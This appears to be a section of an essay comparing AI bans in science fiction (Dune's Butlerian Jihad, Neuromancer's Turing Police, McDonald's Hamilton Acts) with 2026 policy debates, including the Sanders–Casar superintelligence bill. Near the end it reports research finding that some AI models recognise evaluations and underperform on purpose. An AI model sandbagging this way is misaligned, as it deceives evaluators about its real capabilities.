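In the first season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), android workers on Mars attack the shipyards there and kill more than 90,000 people. The Federation, the interstellar union to which Earth belongs, then bans synthetic life. The shipyards had been building a fleet to evacuate the Romulans, a rival people whose sun was about to explode, and after the attack the Federation abandons the rescue. The Romulans, who had no say in the ban, therefore suffer most.

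A secret Romulan order turns out to have sabotaged the androids to bring about the ban. Its members believed that advanced synthetic life would one day summon something that would destroy everyone else. At the end of the season, androids in a hidden colony begin to call on immensely powerful machines for protection, but one of the androids, Soji, shuts off the signal before the machines arrive. The Federation then lifts the ban, just after the clearest sign that the danger was real, perhaps because it has also seen an android choose to prevent it. Neither novel has a similar repeal.

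*The Creator* (2023) has a war in place of McDonald's trade deal. After a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles, the United States blames AI, bans it and attacks New Asia, where robots and people still live together. Its main weapon is NOMAD, an enormous military station that bombs villages and laboratories from above. A robot says that a human coding error caused the explosion. American soldiers hunt for a new enemy weapon, which turns out to be a robot child who can control machines from a distance, much as Aj stops an army in *River of Gods*. The child and a soldier who has changed sides destroy NOMAD. The film doesn't show whether the United States repeals its ban.

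## What the stories contribute to public thinking on AI governance

Politicians now argue about banning AI, and some people who follow those arguments use names from these novels. Herbert's "Butlerian Jihad" seems to have spread furthest, though *Dune* explains far less about how its ban works than *River of Gods* or *Neuromancer* does.

### "Butlerian Jihad" as a political phrase

Essayists were arguing over the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" well before it reached the news. Settecase (2024) answers the question in his title, *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, with "Well, yeah, we do—or we will soon." His subtitle suggests shunning generative AI, so he seems to mean a boycott rather than a war.

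James Poulos takes the other side in The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* He says people have asked him when the real Jihad would start ever since his book *Human Forever* came out in 2021, some wrongly assuming he was in favour. He argues that the West's holy wars killed millions and drove the invention of deadlier weapons, and he notes that in the wider *Dune* lore humanity had to irradiate its own planet to beat the machines. He would rather people chose to press the "off" button. This is close to Settecase's shunning, so the two may disagree more about the name than about what to do.

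The phrase then appeared in coverage of a violent crime. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors have charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and other offences. They say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

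The link to *Dune* is his username on the chat service Discord, which *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* (McBryde and Syndekit, 2026) gives as "Butlerian Jihadist", citing an article in the *Guardian*. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes his online activity in some detail but doesn't mention the username, so the only evidence for it here is one newspaper report, cited second-hand.

Moreno-Gama had joined the public forums of two campaign groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. Both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) counts 34 messages from him in about two years. None contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. Stop AI said that he introduced himself on its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting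 after he was firmly told it would.

If the report is right, the username shows that he knew the phrase and liked it. Even if the charges are true, the username is weak evidence that a novel contributed to the attack.

In late May, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter setting out church teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* is largely about AI, which he wants governments to regulate and "disarm". *Why Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical is Compared to the Butlerian Jihad* (2026), from the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva, describes many memes that paired the Pope's text with stills of Paul Atreides, one captioned "Butlerian Jihad now!" McBryde and Syndekit saw similar posts on Instagram and X announcing that the Pope had finally declared the Jihad.

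It is hard to tell how common the joke was. Associated Press' *‘Love My Woke Pope’* (2026) explains at length why the encyclical went viral and quotes a joke about the Tower of Babel, but does not mention *Dune*. The encyclical is also a poor fit for the comparison to a holy war, because Leo calls the church's doctrine of just war "outdated" in it and presented it alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The fantasy novel he quotes in it is *The Lord of the Rings*.

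McBryde and Syndekit think the people posting these memes have misread Herbert. In their view the Jihad was "a war on technocracy, not technology", and they point out that his last book about it, *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), traces its force to "mob motivation". They are right that Herbert distrusted crusades, but people keep using the meme without mentioning that distrust. In September, CounterVortex (2026) titled a podcast episode about protests against AI *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* and didn't explain the phrase in the summary.

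The phrase does convey how strongly somebody rejects AI. It gives no idea which machines should go or who would remove them.

### "Turing Police" in writing on regulation

Gibson's term has a smaller and more technical following. Steve Ranger's ITPro article *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws*, written shortly before the novel's fortieth anniversary in 2024, compares the Turing Police with the European Union's AI Act. Pesce (2026), in *Turing Police*, goes further and argues that Gibson's Registry is "coming into being". He bases this on one week in June 2026, which began with the US government putting export controls on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and ended with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind floating proposals at a closed G7 meeting for an American-led coalition to govern the most advanced AI.

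Both writers use the Turing Police to discuss inspection, licensing and paperwork. When Pesce writes that nobody will want to risk the Turing Police's ire, he means that companies will give up on useful AI because approval costs too much.

Neither mentions the Hamilton Acts or the Krishna Cops, although McDonald's numbered levels would suit Pesce's subject better than Gibson's ban on improvement does. Somebody may have used McDonald's terms in a policy debate, but there is no well-known example.

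### The fictional designs beside real ones

The EU's AI Act, as Ranger describes it, mainly sorts AI by the risk of its use. For example, it bans social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace, however simple the software is. The authorities in Herbert's, Gibson's and McDonald's fiction instead ban a kind of machine, or a change to one, so a simple program that ranked citizens by loyalty would break neither the Hamilton Acts nor Gibson's treaties. But the Act also has stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and these rules resemble a capability threshold.

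Ranger also notes that Gibson's electromagnetic shotgun would have no single target in practice, because a real AI model runs on many computers at once and anyone can download some models and keep a copy. McDonald came closer on this point, since Mr Nandha thinks of a rogue aeai as something that spreads by replication.

Ranger thought it unlikely that any country would ever make "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence" a crime, but in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would come close to doing so.

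*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that either matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks or is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A new federal agency's duties would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence, which is roughly the job of McDonald's Krishna Cops.

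Gibson's Turing Police leave a brilliant AI alone until somebody tries to improve it. Under this bill, an AI would be illegal as soon as it had the capacity to speed up AI research, even if it was only used for other work. The police would therefore have to measure what the AI can do, and the Hamilton Acts have the same difficulty.

*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, shows how quickly that difficulty arises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. People could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the article points out that "automate" has no such qualifier, and that the bill's sponsors said today's models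 "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw AI that people already use.

If today's models already have a forbidden trait, the permanent ban would already cover them, leaving little for the temporary pause to cover. Sanders and Casar might not mind, since they want the companies to stop, but this fits badly with how they present the bill. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI until a regulator has written safety rules.

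Casar has since said he wants a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. Such a ban would be very close to Gibson's rule. The existing bill would be a poor starting point because, as Reason notes, the term appears in it only once and is not defined.

Pesce expects regulators to sort AI into unregulated, regulated and restricted tiers, but he doubts that a model will stay in its tier. A harness, meaning the software around a model that lets it use tools, check its work and try again, can make a modest model perform like a much stronger one. Developers can also combine models, as Wintermute and Neuromancer combine in Gibson's novel. A product called Fusion joined Fable 5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and scored better than Fable 5 alone.

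His general point seems right, because an inspector who tests a bare model can't also test all the software that people may later attach to it. His examples are weaker. Fable 5 was already under export controls, so Fusion didn't move a permitted model into a forbidden class. And he says only that Gemma 4, a small Google model, "might" come close to a regulated one with the right harness.

The Sanders–Casar bill partly addresses this, because its definition of superintelligence includes AI that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. What the bill covers therefore depends on how "easily" is interpreted. If a skilled team spent a year writing a harness and then published the code, a stranger might be able to download it in five minutes, and the same model would go from legal to illegal that day. Pesce expects regulators to discourage or even ban some of the techniques themselves,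 which would be closer to Gibson's conspiracy charge.

Britain has not enacted a ban on superintelligence, but Breese (2026) reports in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in September that the country had effectively banned it already. He said Britain lacks the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model there.

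A lawyer told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, which is different from the state forbidding the training. But when Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. Another company could presumably train abroad on purpose and sell the model in Britain, which would make other countries havens much as Bharat is for Awadh's breeders. The shortage of data centres may not last either. The government put capacity at 1.6 gigawatts in 2024, and projections for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3.

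Havens are also why supporters of a ban want it to be international. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot". McDonald adds economic motives to this debate, since Awadh signs the Hamilton Acts to get a trade deal and Bharat earns too much from its aeais to follow.

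The soap star's line about knowing to fail a Turing test also resembles later findings about real AI. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* collects evidence that leading AI models can often tell a test from real use, and that some of them then underperform on purpose. McDonald had the idea in print by 2004, but O'Brien doesn't cite him, and the researchers could easily have found the problem in their own results. The same caution applies to most of these parallels, because a novelist can describe a problem decades early without any lawmaker or engineer having learned of it from the novel.

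### Does fiction change what people think?

Many people take it for granted that fiction shapes how the public thinks about AI. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that pop culture has "huge power to shape" how people think, and the article's leading example is *The Terminator*. The political scientist Charli Carpenter is more careful, noting in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that scholars of international relations assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. She interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events to see how they use science fiction.

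These weapons make a good test case because the movement against them is called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a name that seems to come from film. Critics accused it of frightening the public with the label. In a survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question used "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening.

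That result rules out the label as an influence on people's answers, but not the films. Almost everyone who answered had presumably come across the Terminator years before, and changing the wording can't undo that.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then asked about science fiction directly, in a survey experiment that they published in 2018 and described for Good Authority, a political science site. They used the same dispute over autonomous weapons because other writers had claimed that fiction shapes it, but nobody had really tested the claim. The amount of science fiction people watched predicted their attitudes to robots, and later surveys have found similar links for AI and gene editing. But causation can run in either direction, since people who already worry about armed machines may be more likely to watch films about them.

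An experiment that assigns people a film avoids this problem. In one, psychologists showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and the others a different film. The first group had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, which was associated with a stronger sense of connection to them. So a robot film doesn't necessarily make its audience more hostile toward robots.

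These studies all concern robots and technologies, and none tests the effect of a story about a ban. No one knows whether *Neuromancer* makes readers more or less willing to support a real Turing Registry.

When President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, news reports said that he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said the film had given Biden more to worry about. But Reed also acknowledged that Biden may already have been worried, and an order that long takes months to draft. The film may have added some urgency, but it is very unlikely to be the reason for the order.

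### The charge that the stories mislead

The most serious complaint is that the stories could encourage violence. McBryde and Syndekit like Herbert but worry that people will treat the Jihad as a "permission slip for vigilante violence". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the campaign groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. She was talking about activists, but a story in which humanity saves itself by smashing machines could presumably have the same effect.

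Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, gave Goldman a different account. He warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and said that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. If he is right, ignoring peaceful critics is more dangerous than their reading *Dune*. Very few of the millions of people who have read the novel or seen the films have attacked anybody over AI.

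The stories may also give a false idea of whether bans work. A thriller about AI police needs an AI that evades them for much of the book, so it has little room for routine enforcement, such as an inspector finding an illegal system in a company's accounts and quickly having it shut down. Readers of Gibson and McDonald therefore see two bans fail, and could easily conclude that bans always do. *Dune* misleads in the other direction, because its ban is sacred and lasts ten thousand years, which is no guide to what a parliament can manage.

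Ranger doubts that the stories draw attention to the right danger. He thinks ordinary managers who use AI to cut costs could do as much damage as any scheming machine, and the police in these books would have no reason to investigate them.

The best argument for the stories is that they show enforcement problems before anyone has to deal with them. A legislator who remembered Wintermute would ask what happens when somebody joins two AIs that are each legal. Ashok's story would also lead them to ask what happens at the border, and whether the law will mostly catch couriers.

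This defence depends on people knowing the details, but the most widespread phrase, "Butlerian Jihad", comes from *Dune*, which gives the least detail about how to run a ban. Someone who posts "Butlerian Jihad now!" has taken only the wish for a ban from the book. McDonald explains far more about how a ban would be run, but his terms have hardly entered the debate.
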